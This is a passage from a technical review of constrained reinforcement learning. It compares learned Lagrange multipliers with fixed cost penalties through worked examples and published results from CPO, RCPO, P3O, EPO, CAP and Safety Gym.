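The update rule makes λ a running total. If λ starts at 0 and never returns to it, its value is K_I times the sum of cost minus limit over all updates so far. Control engineers call this integral control, in which the controller's output depends on the accumulated error rather than the current error alone. Stooke and colleagues based their analysis on this equivalence.

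The multiplier therefore rises only when the agent violates the limit. For it to go from 0 to an optimal value of λ*, the excess cost must add up to λ*/K_I. With λ* = 1.5 and K_I = 0.01, this is 150 units of cost, or ten updates at 15 over the limit. Cost below the limit later in training lowers λ again, so it cannot reduce this total if λ is to end at λ*.

Another consequence is that λ lags behind cost. While cost is above the limit, λ keeps growing, even if cost is already falling quickly, so it peaks when cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes cost well below the limit, and λ falls until cost comes back up to it. By then λ is at its lowest, and the cycle starts again.

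Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the mathematics for the neural networks of their day, long before deep reinforcement learning. Stooke and colleagues restate it as follows. A system with parameters x minimizes f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In the present setting, f is the negative of the return and g is the cost minus the limit. The parameters follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, and λ grows with the violation at rate α:

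$$\dot x = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g \qquad\qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\, g(x)$$

The dots stand for rates of change over training time. Differentiating the equation for x and substituting the equation for λ gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda\nabla^2 g$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The constraint acts as the spring, pulling x back towards the limit with a force proportional to the violation and to α. A acts as the friction and depends on how sharply return and cost curve around the current policy. Platt and Barr proved that the system settles on the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, and the parameters stay bounded. It can still oscillate on the way there.

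When return and cost are both linear, A is zero and nothing damps the oscillation. This applies to the mixture of a fast and a careful policy in the previous section, whose return and cost are linear in the share of fast episodes. Platt and Barr also saw oscillations that did not die down in a decoding task with a linear objective and a non-linear constraint, until they added a quadratic penalty. In a neural network policy, the curvature varies with the parameters, and no theorem guarantees that it is positive.

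### A policy with one number

Suppose a policy is a single number x, such as a robot's speed. Its return is 20x − x², its cost is 10x and the cost limit is 25. Without the limit, the best choice is x = 10, which has a return of 100 and a cost of 100. With the limit, the best choice is x = 2.5, which has a return of 43.75. At that point the return rises at a rate of 15 per unit of x and the cost at a rate of 10, so the optimal multiplier λ* is 15/10 = 1.5.

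Training follows the two equations

$$\dot x = 20 - 2x - 10\lambda \qquad\qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha(10x - 25)$$

Combining them as before gives

$$\ddot x + 2\dot x + 100\alpha\,(x - 2.5) = 0$$

The friction is 2 and the spring stiffness is 100α. A system of this form oscillates if the friction squared is less than four times the stiffness, so here it oscillates if α is greater than 0.01.

Suppose α = 0.25 and the agent starts at x = 0 with λ = 0, so it initially does nothing and has no penalty. Time is in the units of the equations.

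| Time | Cost | λ | Stage of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Start |
| 0.14 | 25 | 0 | Cost reaches the limit and λ starts to rise |
| 0.42 | 47.7 | 1.05 | Cost peaks |
| 0.79 | 25 | 2.29 | Cost is back at the limit and λ peaks |
| 1.06 | 13.1 | 1.74 | Cost reaches its lowest point |
| 1.43 | 25 | 1.08 | Cost crosses the limit again and λ is at its lowest |
| 1.71 | 31.3 | 1.37 | Cost has a second, smaller peak |

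Cost peaks at about 48, nearly twice the limit, while λ is still only 1.05, which is too low. By the time cost has come back to the limit, λ is 2.29, which is too high. λ peaks 0.28 of a cycle after cost does. Without friction, the lag would be exactly a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle shift in a real training run on DoggoButton1, where cost and the multiplier swung throughout training.

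It is tempting to conclude that α should be below 0.01. The same run with other values shows why this would be a mistake:

| α | Peak cost | Total excess over the limit | Does cost swing below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95 | 1,500 | No |
| 0.01 | 80 | 150 | No |
| 0.25 | 48 | 13 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 34 | 3 | Yes |

The total excess is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, summed over time. Time spent below the limit does not reduce it. With the slowest multiplier, the cost curve is smooth, but after first crossing the limit, cost stays above it for the rest of the run and approaches it only gradually. The convergence proofs cover this regime. A smooth cost curve therefore does not mean few violations, and a run whose cost oscillates can be safer.

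The trend with α agrees with what Stooke and colleagues found on DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50. As they increased K_I, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller, then disappeared, but large values lowered the return. On DoggoButton1, with K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes during the first 500 updates, and the agent earned less reward in the long run than with K_I = 0.001. The one-number example does not show this drop in reward because its cost measurements are exact and its updates are continuous.

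Discrete updates can make the fast settings unstable. If the one-number agent updates x and λ in steps of size η, its swings die out only if η is below 0.02/α. That limit is 0.08 for α = 0.25 and 0.008 for α = 2.5. With α = 0.25 and a step of 0.1, the swings grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says more generally that a multiplier that reacts too slowly permits violations, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative.

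### Noise, delay and the starting value

With the ordinary multiplier update, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Several features of real training make the swings worse than the equations predict.

The cost estimate is noisy because a batch of 13,312 steps contains the ends of only about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps. A single bad episode can therefore make a safe policy look unsafe and raise λ. A small K_I averages this noise over many updates, while a large one passes it on to the policy.

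The cost estimate is also delayed. With 128 steps per pass, an episode of 1,000 steps spans about eight policy updates, so its total cost mixes the behavior of about eight policies. In the one-number example with α = 0.25, delaying the cost measurement by 0.08, a sixteenth of a cycle, cancels the friction, and the swings no longer die out. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that any penalty that switches on only after average cost has exceeded the limit can lag behind the policy if the estimates are delayed.

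A better starting value for λ only partly reduces the overshoot. If the one-number agent starts at x = 0 with λ at its optimal value of 1.5, cost is at first below the limit, so λ falls to 0.56 before cost reaches 25. Cost then peaks at 39, compared with 48 when λ starts at 0. Stooke and colleagues point out that even a lucky start at λ* does not keep λ there, because each pass only partly optimizes the policy. They add that how strongly reward favors costly behavior changes as the agent learns, so the multiplier must change too.

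There is little theory on how to choose the multiplier's starting value. Stooke and colleagues set it to 0 in their experiments. Tessler and colleagues set it to 0.6 in a grid-world task to shorten the early part of training.

The scale of the reward matters as much. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, λ* becomes ten times as large, as would a suitable fixed penalty. In the one-number example, λ* rises to 15. With α still at 0.25, cost now peaks at 91 instead of 48, and the total excess is 60 instead of 13. The oscillation is gone, but only because the multiplier now changes slowly relative to the policy. Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and the learning curves differed dramatically. With the largest rewards, λ had not reached its full value by the end of the run. The cost limit itself doesn't depend on the scale of the reward,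 but a good step size for the multiplier does, so setting a limit only partly spares the designer from tuning to the reward.

### Responses that jump

The one-number policy changes gradually with λ. The agent in the previous section, which has a fast policy and a careful one, instead switches from fast to careful as λ rises past 0.2, and its average cost drops abruptly from 60 to 10. Engineers call a controller that has only extreme settings "bang-bang".

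The multiplier can also jump, as Yu and colleagues describe. Suppose the policy is fixed and has an average cost of c. The dual problem is then to find the λ between 0 and some maximum λ_max that minimizes λ(d − c), where d is the limit. The solution is 0 if c is below d and λ_max if c is above d. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 24.9 gives no penalty, and an average cost of 25.1 gives the maximum penalty. This jump occurs even if the cost estimate is exact.

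Gradient updates avoid the jump by moving λ a small distance in the right direction on each pass, and these small steps cause the lag. A larger step size brings the update closer to the jump, and the run with K_I = 0.1 on DoggoButton1 looks much like a jump.

A common remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. With the bonus, the agent shifts gradually from one option to another as λ changes. But Yu and colleagues note that the bonus doesn't smooth the multiplier's response to the policy. For a fixed policy the bonus is a constant, so the best λ is still 0 or λ_max.

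### A multiplier for every state

A limit on average cost needs only one multiplier. Some recent work instead sets a limit for each state, so that the agent has to be safe wherever it is. This requires a multiplier for each state. Since a robot can be in infinitely many states, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a network that sets the multiplier for each state oscillates more than a single multiplier does. In both cases λ lags and alternates between too little penalty and too much. The network adds a second error because it generalizes between similar states, so raising the multiplier inside a hazard also raises it in the safe area nearby. As the policy improves and the agent visits hazards less often, the network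 gets less data from them and can forget a penalty that is still needed there.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. All the Lagrangian methods used soft actor-critic (SAC), a training algorithm that reuses stored experience, so the differences between them came from how they handled the constraint. Training oscillated strongly both with one ordinary multiplier and with a multiplier network that used the ordinary update. On a navigation task, the network's output barely separated hazards from safe ground, and at high speed it rated almost everywhere as dangerous. Both were baselines for a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, so the researchers had less reason to tune them well. Still, they report that the earlier work that introduced the multiplier network had acknowledged the oscillations as a main limitation.

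### What a fixed penalty avoids

With a fixed penalty, the penalty weight does not respond to cost, so the causes of oscillation described above are absent. The agent trains on the same reward, r − wc, throughout training, which also makes the critic easier to train. Tessler and colleagues train a single critic on r − λc, so every change in λ makes its predictions slightly out of date. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. A fixed weight requires neither slow multiplier updates nor a second critic.

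In the one-number example, a fixed weight w leads to x = 10 − 5w and a cost of 100 − 50w. At w = 1.5, cost rises towards the limit of 25 and never exceeds it, whereas with the learned multiplier at α = 0.25 it peaked at 48. But the final cost is 30 at w = 1.4 and 50 at w = 1, and more training does not reduce either. At w = 2, the agent stays at x = 0 and earns nothing. The learned multiplier brings the final cost to 25 without anyone having to find the weight 1.5 first.

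Platt and Barr compared penalties on the squared violation to rubber bands that pull the system towards the constraint. Weak bands let the system settle in a good place that doesn't quite satisfy the constraint, while strong ones satisfy it quickly but trap the system in a poor solution.

Tessler and colleagues found that the same penalty weight could be too small for one robot and too large for another. They limited the average motor torque of simulated robots to 25%. With a fixed weight of 0.1, a swimming robot ended at 32.8%, while a running robot ended at 13.9% with a reward of about zero. They suggest that a large fixed weight is most harmful at the start of training, when the agent earns little reward and the penalty outweighs it. The agent then learns to avoid cost and ignores the task.

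## Controlled tests of fixed penalties

Experiments can test whether a fixed penalty is as hard to choose in practice as theory suggests. The cleanest design trains the same agent on the same task with several penalty weights and again with a cost limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) did this in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, using neural-network policies on simulated robots. Their constrained agent used CPO, which is designed to keep every policy close to the limit during training, whereas a Lagrangian method is expected to meet the limit only at convergence.

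### One update of CPO

CPO starts from a policy π_k and looks for a better one nearby:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The averages use states that the current policy visits and actions the candidate would take there, so the agent can estimate them from experience it already has. The first expression predicts the gain in return, and the second predicts the candidate's cost. D measures how much the action probabilities change on average, and δ was 0.01 in the experiments.

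CPO first runs the current policy for a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps and estimates its cost and the gradients of return and cost. It then approximates return and cost near the current policy as linear in the network's parameters, and the distance D as quadratic. With a single limit, a formula gives the exact solution to this simplified problem. The formula contains a multiplier on cost, as in a Lagrangian method, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update, so past violations do not build up in it.

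CPO then uses a backtracking line search to check the proposed step against the batch without the linear simplification. If the predicted cost is over the limit or the policy has moved too far, it shortens the step by a constant factor and checks again until the step passes.

Sometimes no step within the allowed distance can satisfy the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and one update can lower cost by at most 6. From a cost of 28, CPO can return to the limit and use any remaining room in the step to raise return. From a cost of 40, it can reach only 34, so it takes the step that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward. It repeats this recovery step at later updates until the limit is within reach.

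Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost of the new policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The last term is the worst possible violation. In it, ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The violation arises because CPO predicts cost on the states the old policy visits, and the new policy may visit others. A smaller δ tightens the bound, but δ must be a hundred times smaller to reduce the violation term tenfold.

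The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical limit. With the experiments' γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the violation term is about 5,600 times ε_c. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound is informative only if ε_c is below about 0.034. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would guarantee compliance every time by penalizing any move away from the current policy. They rejected it because its steps would be too small in practice.

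Even the loose bound assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. That assumption fails because the algorithm uses linear and quadratic simplifications, a finite batch, and an iterative approximation in place of a slow matrix inversion. The line search catches some of the error from the simplifications, but it reuses the same batch, so it has the same sampling error.

To leave a margin below the cost limit, Achiam and colleagues used cost shaping. A second network estimates the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and the algorithm adds this estimate to the cost of each step. The shaped cost is never below the true cost, so keeping the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

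### Penalties of 1, 5 and 50 in Ant-Circle

The 2017 experiments had two kinds of task. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip that crosses it. In Gather, it collects apples for reward and must avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The limits ranged from 0.1 bombs per episode in Point-Gather to a cost of 10 in Ant-Circle and Humanoid-Circle.

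Achiam and colleagues trained the fixed-penalty agents using TRPO with a penalty of 1, 5 or 50 on the shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, agents with a penalty of 1 earned a high return but had a very high cost. Agents with a penalty of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO reached a workable trade-off on the same task without anyone choosing a penalty weight.

The jump between penalties of 1 and 5 resembles the earlier example in which a small change in weight switches an agent from a fast policy to a careful one, but that example does not explain why the return at a penalty of 5 was zero. According to Achiam and colleagues, the best constrained route stays inside the strip and still earns reward. An agent that optimized perfectly would prefer that route to standing still, even under a heavy penalty. More likely, the ant was penalized for leaving the strip before it could run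 well, learned to avoid moving, and never discovered the safe route.

The experiment included no penalty weights between 1 and 5. A weight of 2 or 3 might have worked, though finding it would have taken more training runs. The experiment shows that the outcome is very sensitive to the weight, but it does not establish whether a good weight exists. A later sweep of 25 fixed weights uses a much finer grid.

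In 2017, Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with a method that learned its multiplier and used trust-region updates as close to CPO's as possible. They tried multiplier step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which did better. They trained each method five times on the point-mass tasks and ten times on the others.

CPO kept cost almost exactly at the limit in Point-Circle and Point-Gather, and approximately at it in the other three tasks. With a learned multiplier, cost usually ended within the limit but did not stay there throughout training. In Ant-Circle, cost was acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked. Running increased the reward, so a heavier penalty was needed, and the multiplier took time to rise. A starting multiplier of 1,000 kept the point-mass agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their return.

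These comparisons plot the shaped cost, except in Point-Gather, where the agents trained without shaping. In a separate comparison using the true cost, shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to meeting the limit even without shaping.

Achiam and colleagues presented not having to tune the multiplier's step size as an advantage of CPO, but the algorithm had settings of its own. One controls how much it discounts later costs when estimating cost advantages. With too little discounting, CPO overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps with the more complex robots. They chose 0.5 from three candidates. They also weighted the shaping term by 1 in most tasks and by 0.01 in Ant-Gather.

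CPO had a good record before 2019, when it failed to stay within the constraint limit on Safety Gym. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Achiam, 2021), describes how that benchmark revealed CPO's shortcomings and led to work on a better multiplier update instead.

### Four weights and six robots

Tessler and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2018, using a constrained method that learns its multiplier. Their algorithm, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), updates a critic, a policy and the multiplier λ at different speeds. The critic learns fastest and predicts the penalized reward r − λc. The policy learns more slowly, guided by the critic. The multiplier changes slowest, and is updated using the measured value of the constraint rather than the critic's prediction.

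RCPO handles the constraint separately from the critic because a critic can learn only sums of discounted per-step costs, and a designer may want to limit something else, such as average motor torque or the probability of a crash. It uses the discounted cost to guide policy training but adjusts λ according to the designer's constraint. The convergence proof requires every local minimum of the discounted cost to satisfy that constraint. For a torque limit, a policy that applies no torque is one such minimum.

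The proof also requires the critic to have a larger step size than the policy, but in the experiments the critic's step size was half the policy's. The multiplier's nearly constant step size is another departure from the theory.

The grid-world test compared RCPO with a Lagrangian method that had no critic for the penalty, and it did not include fixed penalties. A rover had to cross a map to a goal, and shorter routes passed more rocks. Each move went in a random direction 5% of the time, so any route near the rocks carried some risk of a crash. Tessler and colleagues set the acceptable crash probability at 1% in one version and 50% in the other. RCPO converged faster and varied less between runs in both versions.

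In the robot test, which limited average motor torque to 25%, Tessler and colleagues trained PPO agents for a million steps, using either RCPO or a fixed penalty weight of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100. Each cell gives the final torque, then the reward.

| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
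| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 35.9%, 1,234 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

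On compliance alone, a heavy fixed penalty did best. Policies trained with a penalty weight of 100 ended within the limit on five robots, compared with four for a weight of 0.1 and three for RCPO. RCPO exceeded the limit by at most 1.7 percentage points, and Tessler and colleagues called these results feasible or nearly so.

The main reason to prefer RCPO over a fixed penalty is its higher reward. On Swimmer, it earned about six times as much as the only fixed weight that met the torque limit. On HalfCheetah, RCPO earned 1,547 but ended slightly over the limit, while the fixed weights that met it earned nothing. On Ant, RCPO earned only 2% more than the fixed weight of 0.1 and finished almost ten points below the limit, leaving much of its allowance unused.

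RCPO did clearly worse than the agent with no penalty on Walker2d. The agent with no penalty already met the limit, at 24.6%, and earned a reward of 3,364. RCPO ended at 25.2% with a reward of 592, which was also less than the agent with a penalty weight of 0.1 earned. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged this exception and said that the Hopper result did not clearly favour either RCPO or the weight of 0.1.

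On Humanoid, no fixed penalty weight met the constraint, and the heaviest gave the highest torque. This contradicts the theory for perfect optimizers, which never choose a higher-cost policy when the penalty is heavier. Torque also rose on Swimmer, from 30.4% with no penalty to 37.4% with a tiny one. The likely cause is imperfect training or chance variation between runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

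Tessler and colleagues argued that one weight does not work across tasks. An agent that can earn a high return, as in Ant, needs a heavier penalty to give up its high-reward behaviour, but the same penalty can ruin an agent that earns little, as in Swimmer. The loss of reward fits this explanation. At a weight of 0.1, Ant kept 77% of its unpenalized reward and Swimmer kept 17%. The constraint results do not fit it, because 0.1 was enough to satisfy the constraint in Ant, which had the higher return, but not in Swimmer.

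Their other reason is that a heavy weight does most harm to an agent early in training. HalfCheetah agents with weights of 0.1 and 100 ended with almost no reward, much like the ants under a penalty of 5 in 2017. The weights in the 2018 test were also even further apart. HalfCheetah's torque fell from 40.8% at a weight of 0.00001 to 13.9% at 0.1, so a weight that meets the 25% limit more closely may lie in the untested gap of four orders of magnitude between them.

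Tessler and colleagues listed insensitivity to reward scale among RCPO's advantages, but in their 2020 reward-scaling test, Stooke and colleagues found that an ordinary learned multiplier was sensitive to it.

### Constant weights that act only above the limit

The fixed penalties in these tests apply to every unit of cost, including cost that the limit allows. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced P3O in 2022, which instead uses the exact penalty described earlier, a constant κ times the predicted cost above the limit. P3O doesn't need to update a multiplier, so it avoids the lag that causes overshoot.

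*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, applies the same idea to limits on individual states. A single constant, which can cover several constraints at once, replaces the network that would otherwise output a multiplier for each state. According to the paper, the multiplier network gives stricter safety guarantees but oscillates.

No fixed penalty is large enough for a state so dangerous that its Lagrange multiplier grows without bound. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* therefore uses the penalized policy's action in such states as a rough starting point for a second stage.

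*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, with suitable settings, an update with an exact penalty has the same solutions as one that slows the approach to the cost limit. The slowed update lets a policy below the limit raise its predicted cost by at most a set fraction of the remaining gap. With a fraction of one half and a limit of 25, a policy at a cost of 15 could move to 20 and then to 22.5.

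Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, tested P3O against other methods and proposed a successor called EPO. (*SafeRL-Kit* uses the same initials for its own, different method.) They argued that a linear penalty is too weak when an agent is far over the limit, so EPO mixes linear and quadratic terms:

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\bigl(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)x^2\bigr)$$

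x is the normalized excess over the limit, and the penalty is zero below the limit. EPO uses the linear term alone when x is at most 0.5, the quadratic term alone when x is above 1, and an equal mixture in between. The linear term is five times the quadratic term at x = 0.2, and the quadratic term is three times the linear term at x = 3.

EPO lowers μ step by step during training, which raises the penalty weight 1/μ, so it is not strictly a fixed penalty. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight never decreases. Gao and colleagues proved that, in the linear region, EPO solves the constrained problem once 1/μ exceeds the optimal multiplier λ*, the same condition that applies to κ.

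The working version also smooths the kink at the limit so that the gradient changes gradually. It replaces x with log(1 + eˣ), which is positive even when x is negative. The agent therefore receives a small penalty just below the limit, and the method loses some of the exactness that the kink provides.

Gao and colleagues compared EPO with P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and two other methods on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and four running or swimming tasks with speed limits. The cost limit was 25 on every task, and each method had three training runs. On the navigation tasks, agents started over the limit. P3O reduced cost slowly because its penalty was too weak for the large initial excess. PPO-Lagrangian was also slow because its multiplier had to grow before it could bring cost down. EPO reached the limit faster and with fewer violations.

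PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than EPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, two of the speed-limited tasks. Gao and colleagues attributed this to the multiplier's slow response, which let the agent exceed the limit and collect extra reward before being penalized, with large swings in constraint cost. Whether the higher return is an advantage depends on how much a designer cares about violations during training. On Ant, CPO's performance converged faster than EPO's, but CPO took more than twice as long to train.

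P3O did poorly on Swimmer. Gao and colleagues attributed this to its sharp switch at the limit, which removes gradient information where the best policies often lie. Because they designed EPO to fix these weaknesses, an independent replication with more than three runs would be useful, even if their curves are accurate.

### A penalty on the model's uncertainty

A penalty can also guard against errors in prediction. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. An error in the model can make an unsafe plan look safe. The paper's method, CAP, therefore adds the model's uncertainty, multiplied by a weight κ, to each plan's predicted cost. A plan with a predicted cost of 20 and an uncertainty of 10 counts as 30 at κ = 1 and as 23 at κ = 0.3, so a limit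 of 25 would allow it only at κ = 0.3.

CAP updates κ by the same rule as a Lagrange multiplier, but κ does not trade reward against cost. In the larger experiments, the planner samples hundreds of action sequences and favours those with the highest reward among the ones that meet the limit with the uncertainty penalty included. If too few sequences meet the limit, it favours those with the lowest cost.

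Ma and colleagues proved that in a finite environment, a large enough uncertainty penalty keeps every policy in training within the limit, with high probability. The penalty in the proof is too conservative to use. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions, 30 rounds of training and a 5% chance of error, its basic term is about 1 after 100 visits to each state-action pair. That equals the highest possible cost of a step, and the formula then multiplies it further. CAP uses a smaller, adjustable penalty instead, so the guarantee no longer applies.

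On 100 random grids of that size, the adaptive weight produced no violating policies in 30 rounds of training. Fixed weights of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0 averaged 0.7, 2.2, 6.0 and 10.2 violating policies, respectively. The adaptive agent also earned more reward than the agents with fixed weights, except the one with a weight of 0. The comparison favours the adaptive agent because its weight starts at 10 and halves until the planning problem has a solution, while the fixed weights never exceed 0.1. Its lack of violations may therefore come partly from the high starting weight and not from the later adjustment.

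Two harder tasks were used to compare the planning agents with PPO-Lagrangian. In HalfCheetah the cost was speed, with a limit of 152, half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. In Car-Racing, which the agent sees only as images, the cost was the number of steps on which the car skidded, with a limit of 0. The planning agents trained for 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing, and PPO-Lagrangian trained for 1,000 on each.

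| Agent | HalfCheetah: return | Cost | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing: return | Cost | Episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, adaptive κ | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Fixed κ = 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Fixed κ = 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| Fixed κ = 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| Fixed κ = 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
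| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,437 | 151 | 108 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |

Agents trained with fixed weights of 1 and 10 committed fewer violations than those trained with the adaptive weight on both tasks, but they earned lower returns. The loss was large at κ = 10 and about a quarter at κ = 1 on HalfCheetah. With κ = 1, the HalfCheetah agent was safe and fairly capable, but the Car-Racing agent barely drove.

On HalfCheetah, CAP matched PPO-Lagrangian's final return and compliance with a tenth of the experience. It exceeded the limit in under 2% of its episodes, compared with 11% for PPO-Lagrangian. After 100 episodes, the same number CAP used, PPO-Lagrangian had no violations, but only because it had not yet learned to run fast enough to exceed the limit. Its return at that point was 670.

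On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian had a lower final cost than CAP, 0.0 against 0.4, and was the only agent in the table to meet the limit of 0. It did so by learning to stand still, which explains its negative return. The paper is inconsistent about which agent had more violations during training. The main comparison gives 101 episodes for PPO-Lagrangian and 93 for CAP, but the appendix describes CAP as having more violations.

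## The Safety Gym comparison of 2019 and its replications

Most of the controlled tests covered only a few tasks, but in 2019 Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on all 18 Safety Gym environments that have costs. They tested two algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and three that try to keep average cost at or below 25: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds in each environment, for a total of 270 runs.

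Ray, Achiam and Amodei divided each agent's return, excess cost and cost rate by those of unconstrained PPO in the same environment, so PPO scores 1 on every measure. They then averaged the results over environments and seeds. They tuned the settings by hand until each type of algorithm performed reasonably, and cautioned that better settings might exist.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
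|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed more than 97% of PPO's excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of its return. CPO kept most of PPO's return but also more than half of its excess cost. CPO's violation was about half that of TRPO, which is the closer comparison because CPO is a modified TRPO.

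Noise may account for the small violations that remain under the Lagrangian methods. Cost below the limit does not offset cost above it, so an agent whose cost fluctuates around the limit of 25 has a violation score above zero even if its average cost is exactly 25.

The cost rates are harder to interpret because they are relative to PPO's. An agent with a relative rate of 0.245 meets the limit of 0.025 only where PPO's own rate is about 0.10 or less. Ray and colleagues also thought that this type of algorithm could reduce its cost rate only so far. It learns from its latest experience and then discards it, so it has to keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

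Ray and colleagues trained no agent in the benchmark with a fixed penalty above zero, so the results compare constrained methods only with one another and with agents that ignore cost. They cited three earlier papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, for their claim that fixed penalties cause problems in practice.

### Why CPO lost its lead

In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept cost at or near the limit in all five tasks, while agents with a learned multiplier drifted over it during training. In the 2019 experiments, CPO ended over the limit in virtually every environment. Achiam worked on both papers, so a poor understanding of CPO is unlikely to have caused the 2019 violations.

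Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's constraint violations to approximation errors in its update and inferred that the Safety Gym environments are harder than the earlier tasks. They also left out cost shaping, the learned prediction of future failures that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017. That omission probably explains only part of the violations, because CPO came close to the limit without shaping in 2017.

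The two methods also respond differently to the same kind of error, which may explain why approximation hurt CPO more. Suppose an agent's cost is 40 and CPO plans a step to bring it down to the limit of 25, but the prediction is too optimistic by 15, so cost stays at 40. If the next prediction is wrong by the same amount, cost stays at 40 again, because CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at every update and doesn't correct for earlier errors. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising for as long as measured cost is above the limit, whatever the reason. This accumulation removes persistent errors, but it also causes overshoot.

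The averages by robot show where the gap was widest. Each cell gives return, then violation.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 | 1.005, 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.794, 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 | 0.552, 1.065 |

On Doggo, CPO had slightly more excess cost than PPO and about half its return. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit to within noise but earned no reward. PPO and TRPO, which ignored cost, both learned to control the robot, so the tasks were learnable. Ray and colleagues concluded that constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe walking and need further research.

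A robot that stands still outside the hazards has zero cost and zero violation, so under the ranking rule that Ray and colleagues adopted, it ranks above any robot that completes its task at a cost over the limit. The violation score alone therefore cannot distinguish an agent that has learned to avoid hazards from one that has learned not to move. Heavy fixed penalties had much the same effect in the 2017 and 2018 tests, where ants and HalfCheetahs earned almost no reward. Without results for a fixed-penalty agent on Doggo, it is unclear whether the learned multiplier did any better there than a heavy constant would have.

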